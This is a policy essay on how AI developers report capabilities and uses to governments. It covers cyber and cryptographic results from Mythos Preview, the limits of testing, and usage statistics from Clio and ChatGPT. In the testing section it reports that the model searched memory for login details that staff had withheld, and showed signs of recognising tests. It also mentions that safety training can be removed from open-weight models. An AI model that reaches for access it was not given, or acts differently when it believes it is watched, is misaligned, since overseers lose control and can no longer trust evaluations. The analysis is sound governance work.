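A second attack, on AES, was even further from practical use. AES is a cipher that protects much of the world's data by scrambling it in repeated rounds. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 rounds instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attacker would first have to persuade the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which is impossible.

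A report to government about these results would need to describe the capability, because officials might not otherwise think to check other ciphers. It would also need to make clear that there is no current target, so that officials don't tell banks to replace encryption that still works. Anthropic gave US officials and industry partners advance copies of its findings and asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people use.

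The AES result also shows why it can be hard to decide when to report. The model came up with the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Requiring developers to report every suspected finding would flood officials with mistakes, but waiting for confirmation could leave officials uninformed for weeks. A sensible rule might require early notice only when the suspected flaw is in a system already in use.

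### Success in a test and success in the world

Tests often leave out obstacles that an attacker would face. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences.

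A real flaw may also be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many video services rely on. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

People can lose the distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it when they pass on a test result. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies carried out together. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An anonymous official said the model had identified certain flaws within hours, which didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. A government deciding whether to shut down a system would need to know which account was right.

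#### A trial with novices

In biology, good answers from an AI model may not help someone complete the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

This is better evidence about practical use than a written exam, because the novices had to do the work themselves. A model can explain a technique correctly to somebody who then contaminates the sample or doesn't notice that a step has failed. In its system card, Anthropic similarly warns about its own trial of written instructions that even a perfect set would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

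The trial found no significant difference, meaning it couldn't distinguish any effect from chance. The models may still have helped, since a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. The participants were also novices, so the trial doesn't show how much the models would have helped an experienced biologist.

Later models may change the result. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a set of virology questions that include images, on which human experts averaged 22%. A model that can interpret a photograph might help a novice notice a mistake at the bench, which written instructions can't do. But only another laboratory trial could show whether novices would complete more of the work. Governments should therefore treat Hong and colleagues' finding as evidence about the models of mid-2025 and repeat the trial with much stronger ones.

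### Capabilities that tests miss

Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is, for example when a tester stops after the first attempt. The AES research nearly failed for this reason. At first the model made no serious attempt at the problem because it treated progress as impossible. A researcher wrote a message explaining that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. The model then reorganised its own working instructions to search for new ideas, and after a few more encouraging messages it found the attack.

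The choice of tools can matter as much as the prompt. In an Anthropic test of how much a model can speed up a piece of code, Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard tools and 427 times faster with experimental ones. Only the second result exceeded the 200-fold improvement that Anthropic treats as equivalent to eight hours of work.

Time and computing budgets also limit what testers see. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the AI Security Institute's second simulated attack, which targeted industrial equipment. The institute warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its performance on these simulations was also still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. In May a newer version completed the industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts,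 according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version may simply have been better, but an official who had concluded from April's result that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment would have been wrong within weeks.

Some tests are too easy to show how capable a model is. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, in all ten attempts at each, so its score shows only the minimum level of its hacking ability.

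Sometimes a use is unknown because nobody has looked for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Even a careful developer can't test everything before release. An official who read all of the more than 240 pages of Anthropic's April system card would not have learned that the model could weaken a proposed encryption standard.

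Test conditions may also differ too much from ordinary work. Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly. Staff discovered only by using early versions of Mythos Preview that the model sometimes took reckless shortcuts, such as searching a computer's memory for login details they had deliberately withheld. In about 29% of conversations in its main behavioural tests, Anthropic also found signs inside the model that it was considering whether it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently.

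A statement that testers "found no dangerous capability" means little unless the developer also explains what the testers tried. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that late in its testing it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

### Does a duty to report discourage testing?

The 2024 American proposal asked companies only for the results of red-teaming they had already done, so a company that had done none would have had no results to report.

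A duty to report dangerous uses found in safety testing can penalise companies that test more carefully. Suppose two companies train similar models. The first spends two months on difficult tests, discovers that its model can attack hospital computers, and reports this. Officials ask for more information, which delays the launch. If a criminal later uses the model against a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can show that the company knew of the danger. The second company runs a few easy tests, reports that it found nothing, and releases its model on time. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that even their voluntary scheme could penalise careful companies in this way.

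Developers may worry about losing customers as well as about lawsuits. Finley reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Whatever the reason for that order, other developers could conclude that telling officials about a powerful capability may lead to a similar restriction.

The objection is serious but easy to overstate. Developers need to test anyway to find out whether a model is good enough to sell and whether it might damage their own systems. Ignorance also does not always protect them from liability, as the European liability directive shows.

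Anthropic's openness about Mythos Preview is weak evidence against the objection. The company won praise for it, including from the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), which called its approach "public-spirited", and later sold security products based on similar models. A company has less reason to look for a finding that would only delay a launch. This disincentive is probably strongest for optional work, such as a second month of elicitation or a test for a danger that nobody else has considered.

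One remedy is to make certain tests compulsory, so that a company gains nothing by skipping them. In the example, both companies would have had to test whether their models could attack computers. But a company can comply with a badly designed requirement while learning very little. It could test the finished product with all its safeguards, give it few tools and stop after the first refusal. A list of required tests also goes out of date, as Cybench did. A useful requirement would have to specify how thoroughly companies test as well as what they test for, for instance by making them test a version without safeguards and report how much time and computation they spent.

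Governments could also limit how they use the reports. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest specific assurances about this, and possibly some protection from liability. Confidentiality alone isn't enough, because an official who keeps a finding secret can still use it against the company that reported it. But complete immunity would go too far, since a company could report that its model helps people attack hospitals, release it unchanged and leave the victims with no claim. It would be better if nobody could use the report itself as evidence against the company, but the company remained responsible for what it did after it learned of the danger.

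A third remedy is for governments to run tests themselves. The AI Security Institute's work on Mythos Preview shows this is possible, and the American order of June 2026 invites developers to lend their models for cyber tests. When officials do the testing, a company can't keep a capability hidden by choosing not to look for it. But Mulani and Whittlestone point out that a government may lack the staff or expertise for some tests, and that officials can't learn everything by using a finished model. Officials also can't test a model a company declines to share.

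Government testing is more useful alongside the other two remedies than as a replacement for them. The institute could repeat a few of a developer's tests, chosen at random, with more effort than the developer spent, and compare the results. If the institute's testers often found much more, officials would have good reason to distrust the rest of that developer's report.

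## Why no developer can list every use

Careful planning and thorough testing can lengthen a developer's list of uses, but they can't complete it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 report discussed earlier, gives the "unusually broad" range of possible uses as one technical reason why the risks of general-purpose AI are hard to manage. Breadth alone doesn't make a list impossible, because somebody with enough patience can write a very long one. The case that no list can be both complete and informative rests on four premises:

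1. A use depends on the model, the tools connected to it, the person using it and the setting, so the possible combinations multiply.
2. Some of a model's abilities are unknown when the developer releases it.
3. Other people change the model afterwards by adding tools or training it further.
4. A list broad enough to be complete gives officials too little to act on.

The first three premises imply that any detailed list will leave something out, and the last implies that making the list broader won't help.

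### How combinations multiply

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people use a model in 20 sectors, such as farming, banking and nursing, for 30 kinds of task, such as summarising, translating and ranking. The model may work without tools or with one of four: web search, email, a company database or a robot arm. That makes five tool settings. The user may be an expert, an employee without special training, a member of the public or a child. The number of combinations is:

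20 × 30 × 5 × 4 = 12,000

The recommended length for intended uses on the European form is 200 words. At ten words per combination, a developer could list 20 of the 12,000 combinations. Listing them all would take 120,000 words.

If the model could use several tools at once, four tools would allow 16 settings instead of five, because each could be on or off. That would raise the total to 38,400, and each additional tool would double it.

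These details matter because they can change what an official should do. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's notes can check it against the originals. If a relative asks for the same summary and the model can also send emails, the notes could end up with strangers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting, connected tools and interactions with other systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by experts from companies, universities and public bodies, similarly says that gains in capability increasingly come from combining models with tools and working environments.

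Many of the 12,000 combinations are absurd. If nine in ten are, 1,200 remain, which is still 60 times as many as the form has room for. But 1,200 entries fit in a spreadsheet, and a language model could draft them in minutes, much as GPT-4 drafted 138 uses of facial recognition for Herdel and colleagues. The number of combinations therefore makes a complete list long and tedious to write, but not impossible.

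The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) that no procedure could list every use of a screwdriver. He reasons that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order.

The step about order is doubtful. A computer could in principle print every possible sentence of up to 50 words in alphabetical order, and the printout would include every use that can be described in one of those sentences. It would also include a vast amount of nonsense, and somebody would have to try the uses to find out which were real.

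Kauffman's better argument is that a screwdriver's uses include those that combine it with other objects, and nobody can list objects that don't exist yet. Before paint tins existed, nobody could have listed opening one as a use. People can combine an AI model with software, machines and other companies' products, and the makers of these keep releasing new ones.

### Abilities that are unknown at release

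*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early statement of this premise. Developers can predict quite accurately how much a model's average error on a broad collection of text will fall as they add computation, data and weights, but they can't predict as well when a particular ability will appear. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day.

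One example is arithmetic in GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time.

Part of such a jump can come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right 43% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right about 8% of the time (0.43³). A larger model that gets each digit right 93% of the time will get the whole answer right about 80% of the time. Accuracy per digit has roughly doubled, while the score has risen tenfold. A developer that had measured accuracy per digit would have been less surprised. But a customer needs the whole answer to be right, so for practical purposes the larger model has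 a new use.

A developer can catch this kind of jump by testing each new model, provided it thinks of the right test. More worryingly, Ganguli and colleagues claim that because people can type anything into a model, "certain capabilities (or even entire areas of competency) may be unknown" until somebody happens to try them. They demonstrated this with a use they oppose. Using data on more than 7,000 defendants in Florida, they described defendants to language models and asked whether each person would commit another crime. Developers did not typically offer language models for this purpose, but the researchers needed only a written prompt to try it.

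#### A language model that controls robots

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the company's demonstrations showed the model operating ordinary computer programs and making 3D models of objects such as a house and a car's transmission. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was strikingly good. Other people had it slice cucumbers and drive a car around a parking lot, and it briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robots.

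A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better still in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published in November. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored attempts, and the next best model, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded in 43.

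The results varied greatly by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But none of the models put any laundry in the washing machine, and together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes. A developer that listed "controls humanoid robots" as a use would mislead people who wanted a robot to do their laundry, while listing "plays the toy piano" would give a factory inspector little reason to think the model could also fit parts on a production line.

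These abilities also change quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 19.6% success rate, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by a company that ranks robot-control systems, put general language models in first and second place, ahead of every system designed for robots. Nine of its top ten systems had come out within the previous three months.

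Gains between versions are weaker evidence for the premise than Astra's first week, because a new version is a new model and its developer can write a new description. Fast progress shows how soon a list goes out of date, but not that a developer missed abilities a particular model already had.

Even the first week is less clear-cut than it looks, because OpenAI employs people who work on robots, and they may have tried Astra on one before its release. Kai Williams also writes that the 3D models made people wonder whether Astra would be good at robotics, so they could guess one ability from another. Still, an official in charge of factory machinery would have had little reason to investigate a model whose demonstrations included formatting legal documents and using a government website.

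The skill is not yet very practical. The September model paused for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and one robotics researcher told Kai Williams that it was "not very useful" for now. A regulator who learned of the skill at this stage would have time to prepare before many factories adopted it.

#### A language model that designs proteins

Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised AI models. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose GPT-6 models could design a protein's shape and its sequence of building blocks by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on these designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Many medicines work by binding to a target in the body, so medicines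 regulators would be interested in this skill, and biosecurity officials might be too.

らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese news item, quotes OpenAI's statement that an internal research model matched or outperformed specialised models on many protein design tasks. A developer can therefore know about capabilities that its customers have no way to discover.

OpenAI had released its first GPT-6 model 82 days before the announcement. Before arranging laboratory tests, its scientists presumably suspected that the models could design proteins, and they may have deliberately trained or tested for the skill. So a developer can know about an ability that the government doesn't. An unlisted ability supports the claim that a complete list is impossible only if the developer didn't know about it either. If the developer did know, the problem is late reporting, which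 a deadline could fix.

### What other people change after release

The effect of later changes depends on whether the developer serves the model online or lets people download it.

When a developer serves a model online, the model's weights stay on computers the developer controls. Customers can still connect the model to their own tools, and can train it further if the developer offers that service. Ganguli and colleagues describe an early case involving the text adventure game AI Dungeon. Its makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject, so a product that seemed to have one purpose gave them the full range of GPT-3's abilities. Customers could reach GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service, so the company could at least have noticed and restricted such a use.

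A developer can't list every use of an "open-weight" model, one whose weights anybody can download. Suppose a developer publishes such a model in January with a complete list of its uses. In March a hobbyist connects it to a laboratory robot. In May a company trains it on tax rulings, and in June somebody strips out its safety training and shares the result. None of these people has to tell the developer, and the developer can't recall the copies. By summer, the list no longer covers the versions many people are using.

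Williams and colleagues cite research on cheaply removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a model that Meta released for download. They warn that the risks from modification may be even greater when a developer releases the weights or when the original model is highly capable.

Few governments seem ready to deal with this. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on measures that included their capacity to govern data, supply chains and open-source AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements.

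Downloadable weights make it easier for a government to learn what a model can do. A university or public agency can test its own copy for years without the developer's permission, and that copy won't change, whereas a developer can update an online model while officials are still studying the previous version. But information about how people use an open-weight model is scattered across the computers of everyone who runs the model, and the developer usually sees none of it.

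Developers therefore cannot list every use of either an online or an open-weight model, but the consequences differ. The developer of an online model can add uses to its list as it learns of them, and can block those it dislikes. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that its list is incomplete.

### Why a broader list doesn't help

A developer could avoid all these gaps by writing in more general terms, but its list would then be vague, like the broad statements of intended use discussed earlier. With the invented numbers above, it could name all 20 sectors in about 20 words. Each entry would cover 600 combinations of task, tools and user, so a health official who read "healthcare" wouldn't know whether people used the model to write appointment letters or to choose drug doses.

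OpenAI's publicity for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by Kai Williams, said, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." People control robots from computers, so the claim covers robotics, but nobody could have worked out from it that roboticists in particular should pay attention.

However, this premise holds only for lists that name uses without describing them. A broad entry is much more informative when the developer adds how common the use is, what testers found or which customers must meet extra conditions. For example, a health official could act on a hypothetical entry such as "healthcare: 3% of conversations, mostly explaining hospital letters, not tested for dosing", even though it is as broad as "healthcare" alone. The other premises don't prevent a developer from giving such details about the uses it knows.

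### When most use is ordinary

Even if a model has endless possible uses, most actual use may fall into a few categories, such as writing and coding. A short list could then cover nearly everything people do with it, and the remaining uses might seem too rare to worry about.

The trouble is that a tiny share of a huge number can still be large. Suppose that a developer's list covers 99.99% of a billion conversations. The other 0.01% amounts to:

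1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 conversations

If people use a model 100,000 times in ways its developer didn't list, and one in a thousand of those uses contributes to serious harm, there will be 100 harmful cases that the list doesn't cover.

Rare uses are also easy to miss. A use that makes up 0.01% of conversations will appear once, on average, in a random sample of 10,000, but it has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If only ten conversations in a billion involve help with a biological weapon, a random sample of a million has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

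The calculation shows that a list can cover almost all of a model's use and still omit what a government most needs to know, so officials shouldn't judge a list by the share of use it covers. It doesn't prove that rare uses matter, since the 100,000 conversations could all be trivial.

### When regulators need only some of the uses

A better objection is that no regulator wants the whole list. A medical regulator, for example, doesn't need to know that people use a model for advice on tomato plants. Ziosi and colleagues describe one way to divide the work. A risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes "use-case profiles", which give separate guidance for sectors such as finance and healthcare. In the invented example, a health official who asked only about healthcare would face 600 combinations instead of 12,000, and could ignore most of the 600.

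This objection is largely right, and it weakens the argument considerably in practice. But it assumes that somebody can recognise a consequential use in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 notes that the risk of academic cheating with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year. One pupil's essay does little harm, but cheating became important because so many pupils did it. A developer that reported only catastrophic risks would have left it out.

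Officials can partly avoid the problem by starting from the harm, because there are far fewer ways to harm a hospital than uses of a language model. An official can ask whether the model would help someone lock the hospital's computers or steal its records, without knowing what else people do with the model. This works well for harms officials already have in mind, but less well when a model acquires a skill that nobody had associated with it, as a factory inspector would have found with GPT-6 Astra in September.

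### When the product is not AI

Governments regulate other versatile products without knowing everything people will do with them. Williams and colleagues use medicines, aircraft, chemicals and food as case studies, because companies further down the supply chain can alter or misuse those products too. The duties on chemicals and medicines described earlier don't depend on a complete list of uses either.

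These examples refute the argument that a developer who can't list every use shouldn't have to describe any. They are less helpful in deciding how much a developer should describe. A customer can retrain a model, whereas a solvent's chemistry stays the same after the sale. A new aircraft design takes years to develop, but GPT-6 Astra's successor came two months later and had twice its success rate on XDOF's tasks.

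Computers are a harder comparison, because a laptop is about as versatile as a model and governments don't normally ask laptop makers what their customers will do. But governments have two reasons to ask more of a model's developer. First, someone who wants to design a protein on a laptop must know how or find software made for the job, while a general-purpose model can supply much of the skill itself, so its developer has contributed more to the result. Second, a laptop maker usually doesn't know how its laptops are used after the sale, while a developer that serves its model online can keep records of use. The second reason doesn't apply to open-weight models.

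### What a developer can still be expected to answer

Even honest developers would break a law that required them to list "all uses", because they can't provide a complete list. Cautious developers would write a catch-all such as "any task involving text". A missing entry is also weak evidence of dishonesty, because every detailed list has gaps.

But the fact that no developer can list every use doesn't excuse leaving out a use the developer knows about. OpenAI may not have known in early September that Astra could control a robot arm. It clearly knew by late November, because 量子位 reports that its president, Greg Brockman, had publicly praised GPT-6.2 Astra's results in robotics by then. If OpenAI left robots out of a description of that model now, an official could fairly ask why.

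A developer can say what it has trained a model to do, which customers it is selling to and which dangers it has tested for, all without predicting what every user will try. An official can judge each answer by what the company knew at the time.

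## What records of actual use show

A developer can't predict every use of its model, but it can count past uses if it runs the model on its own computers. For years developers published little about these uses. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, gives four reasons: people tell chatbots sensitive things, reading the conversations can distress staff, usage figures could help competitors, and people send millions of messages a day. Anthropic and OpenAI now avoid most of these problems by having AI models read samples of conversations and publishing only totals.

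### From a conversation to a percentage

In this invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her mother, whom she names, is 84 and has fallen twice at night. She mentions their village of 100 people and asks how to make the bedroom safer.

Anthropic's system, Clio, would handle her conversation like this, if it was in the sample:

1. A model summarises the conversation by answering a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The summary might be "advice on preventing falls for an elderly parent".
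2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and description, such as "advice on caring for elderly relatives".
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues count anything that could identify a small group as private, so the village would have to go as well as the mother's name.
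6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

Nobody chooses Clio's categories in advance, so it can reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information.

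Both results come from Anthropic's own tests, and artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones. Outsiders have started to examine the privacy claim. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the method costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about $490 for a million, so a large developer could hardly tell an official that it is too expensive.

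OpenAI sorts messages into a fixed list of categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a main sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, with one message taken from each. A program removed identifying details, and a model then gave each message one of 24 labels. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing by itself. The researchers combined the labels into seven topics.

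The woman's message would probably get the label "how-to advice" or "health, fitness, beauty or self-care", both of which fall under the topic "practical guidance". The published total wouldn't show that the message concerned an elderly person, a detail that Clio would preserve.

No researcher read the ChatGPT messages. To check the classifier, Chatterji and colleagues compared its choices with people's on a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

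#### A mathematical guarantee of privacy

Fixed categories make it easier to compare one month with the next. They also allow a formal guarantee of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues say is difficult to give for written descriptions like Clio's.

OpenAI publishes regular updates of its figures under the name Signals. According to the notes to the first version, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts before calculating the shares, enough to satisfy a standard called differential privacy with a parameter ε of 2. Roughly, this means adding or removing any one message can't change the probability of a published result by more than a factor of e², or about 7.4, apart from a very small allowance for failure. The guarantee covers single messages, so it gives weaker protection to a person who sent thousands of them.

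The noise hardly affects common uses but can hide rare ones. If it adds or removes 20 messages, a category with 214,000 messages would change by about a hundredth of a percent, while a category with ten could triple or vanish. Clio's minimum group size can also hide rare uses. Both methods are reasonable ways to protect privacy, but a government worried about a handful of dangerous users won't find them in the published totals.

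### What the newest figures show

OpenAI released version 3.0 of Signals on 26 October 2026. It covers a million messages a month from individual adult accounts, from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of its spreadsheets and found large changes:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
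|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, maths and data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related messages, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Looking things up now accounts for about one message in five, roughly level with writing, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Economic Index. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into more than 30 types of model output. Explanations made up 17% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth.

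Anthropic also began to sample conversations every day, whereas earlier editions had each used a single week. The choice of week can greatly affect the figures. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. An official who accepts figures from one week should therefore ask which week it was.

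Both companies have also published studies of particular groups. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) divides work messages across nearly 100 countries into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials, which could be much more useful to an education ministry than the seven topics. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions for a November study of scientific research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

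#### Do a few categories cover most use?

In the September 2026 figures, practical guidance, writing and looking things up make up roughly 70% of ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues found about 77% for the same three topics in their earlier sample. A developer could fairly tell a government that these three topics cover most of what individuals do with its chatbot.

Use appears concentrated partly because the topics are so broad. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring a child in algebra, planning a marathon and asking about a rash. The top three of Anthropic's more than 30 output types cover 43% of conversations. When Tamkin and colleagues sorted a million Claude conversations in 2024, the largest of their top-level categories, web and mobile app development, had just over 10%. Use appears less concentrated when a company divides its data more finely, so a figure such as "three categories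 cover 70%" means little without the list of categories.

#### Unexpected uses

Two results in the ChatGPT study contradicted other research. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming, whereas a study of Claude had found that programming made up about a third of work-related conversations. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, whereas an earlier ranking, compiled from forum posts and articles, had put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think that ranking relied on unrepresentative material. This seems right, since people rarely post on forums about routine uses such as correcting grammar.

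The uses in Clio's narrower groups are stranger. Tamkin and colleagues picked out groups of people who asked Claude to interpret their dreams, run tabletop role-playing games as the "Dungeon Master", or model traffic flow. A developer might have foreseen any of these uses, but probably wouldn't have listed the first two in a statement of intended use. The traffic models could interest a transport authority if engineers were using them on real roads, but it's not clear from the group's title whether they were.

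People also use chatbots for work outside their own profession. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) reports that, among more than 800,000 messages from American users, 43.5% of those that belonged to a specific occupation were about another occupation's tasks. One example is a small-business owner reviewing a contract. A regulator of legal services that asked only how many lawyers used ChatGPT would miss that person, who needs more protection than a lawyer does.

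#### Misleading trends

The fall in technical help from 13.5% to 4.6% probably means that people now use OpenAI's models to write code elsewhere, not that they have stopped. Signals excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Chatterji and colleagues suggested in 2025 that programming had moved to such agents and to the API. A use can therefore shrink in the figures for one product while it grows in another.

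A type of use can also grow while its share of total use falls. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from 47% to 27%, but the number of work-related messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day because total use grew so quickly. A labour ministry would draw opposite conclusions from the share and the number, so it should ask for both.

Small differences between releases may not reflect any change in use. Chatterji and colleagues put writing at 36% of messages in July 2024, but the figure for the same month in version 3.0 of Signals is 34.1%. Southern also notes that the new data show a smaller increase in information-seeking than earlier data did.

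### Whose use the totals leave out

The biggest gap in these records is business use. Tamkin and colleagues excluded every customer on Anthropic's business plans and everyone who used the API. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, and warns that this probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Regulators are most concerned about uses by hospitals, banks and recruitment firms, which mostly buy business plans or build on the API.

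Both companies have started to fill this gap. OpenAI publishes separate figures on organisations, by industry and business function. In January, Anthropic (2026) described API traffic, which is mostly business use, as part of its regular analysis. Its figures leave out traffic that reaches Claude through another firm's cloud service. Some customers have "zero retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their data. This protects patients and bank customers but leaves the developer with nothing to sample later. A government would have to ask these customers how they use the models.

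Developers see even less when people download a model and run it themselves. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for informing the government about usage, but that monitoring use is often infeasible for developers of open-weight models. Public collections of conversations are a partial substitute, but they can be unusual. Tamkin and colleagues compared two of them with Claude's data and found that one contained many requests for image-generator prompts, while people in the other spent more time testing the models' limits.

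#### Missing people and hidden purposes

The ChatGPT samples leave out people under 18, people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations. Chatterji and colleagues also removed accounts that OpenAI had banned. Most of these exclusions have good reasons, but the last one removes many of the people most likely to have misused the model. Someone banned in March for writing malware would be missing from a study done in June. The published shares therefore can't show even roughly how common misuse is.

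The classifier can also miss purposes that people hide or don't mention, because it infers a purpose from the text of a conversation. If a manager pastes in 20 CVs and asks for a one-line summary of each, the label will probably be about writing or summarising, though the manager is screening job applicants. A fraudster's request for help with a polite letter to a pensioner looks like anyone else's. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own categories in the June report, observing that the type of output doesn't reveal what the output is for.

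Looking at many accounts together can expose some misuse that no single conversation would show. Anthropic, for example, used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam designed to rank highly in search engines, and banned it. A developer's safety staff may therefore know a good deal about misuse that never appears in its published statistics. An official who wants to know about misuse should ask for the number and type of enforcement actions as well as the usage shares.

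#### Categories the company chose

OpenAI's labels describe what the user wants the model to do, not the sector in which they use it. There are labels for translation and cooking, but none for hiring, policing or lending. A financial regulator therefore couldn't use the 24 spreadsheets to find out how many people ask ChatGPT whether to take out a loan.

This may not be deliberate. OpenAI adapted the list from one its research teams used to study which capabilities people wanted, and it suits that purpose well. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that, in general, the analyses AI labs publish "often answer the lab’s questions" and not those of outside researchers.

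Anthropic responded with a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the totals independently, without access to the conversations. The same arrangement would suit a regulator. A health ministry could write a question, such as how often people ask about the dose of a medicine, and the developer could answer it from existing conversations. The ministry would still have to trust the developer to do this properly, but it would no longer be limited to the categories the developer chose.

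### Checks from outside the companies

Researchers can also survey people or ask them to share their conversations. A Gallup study reported in November 2026 surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 and found that a third had used AI as a companion. The ChatGPT study found much less use of this kind, perhaps because it counted messages rather than people. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play another 0.4%.

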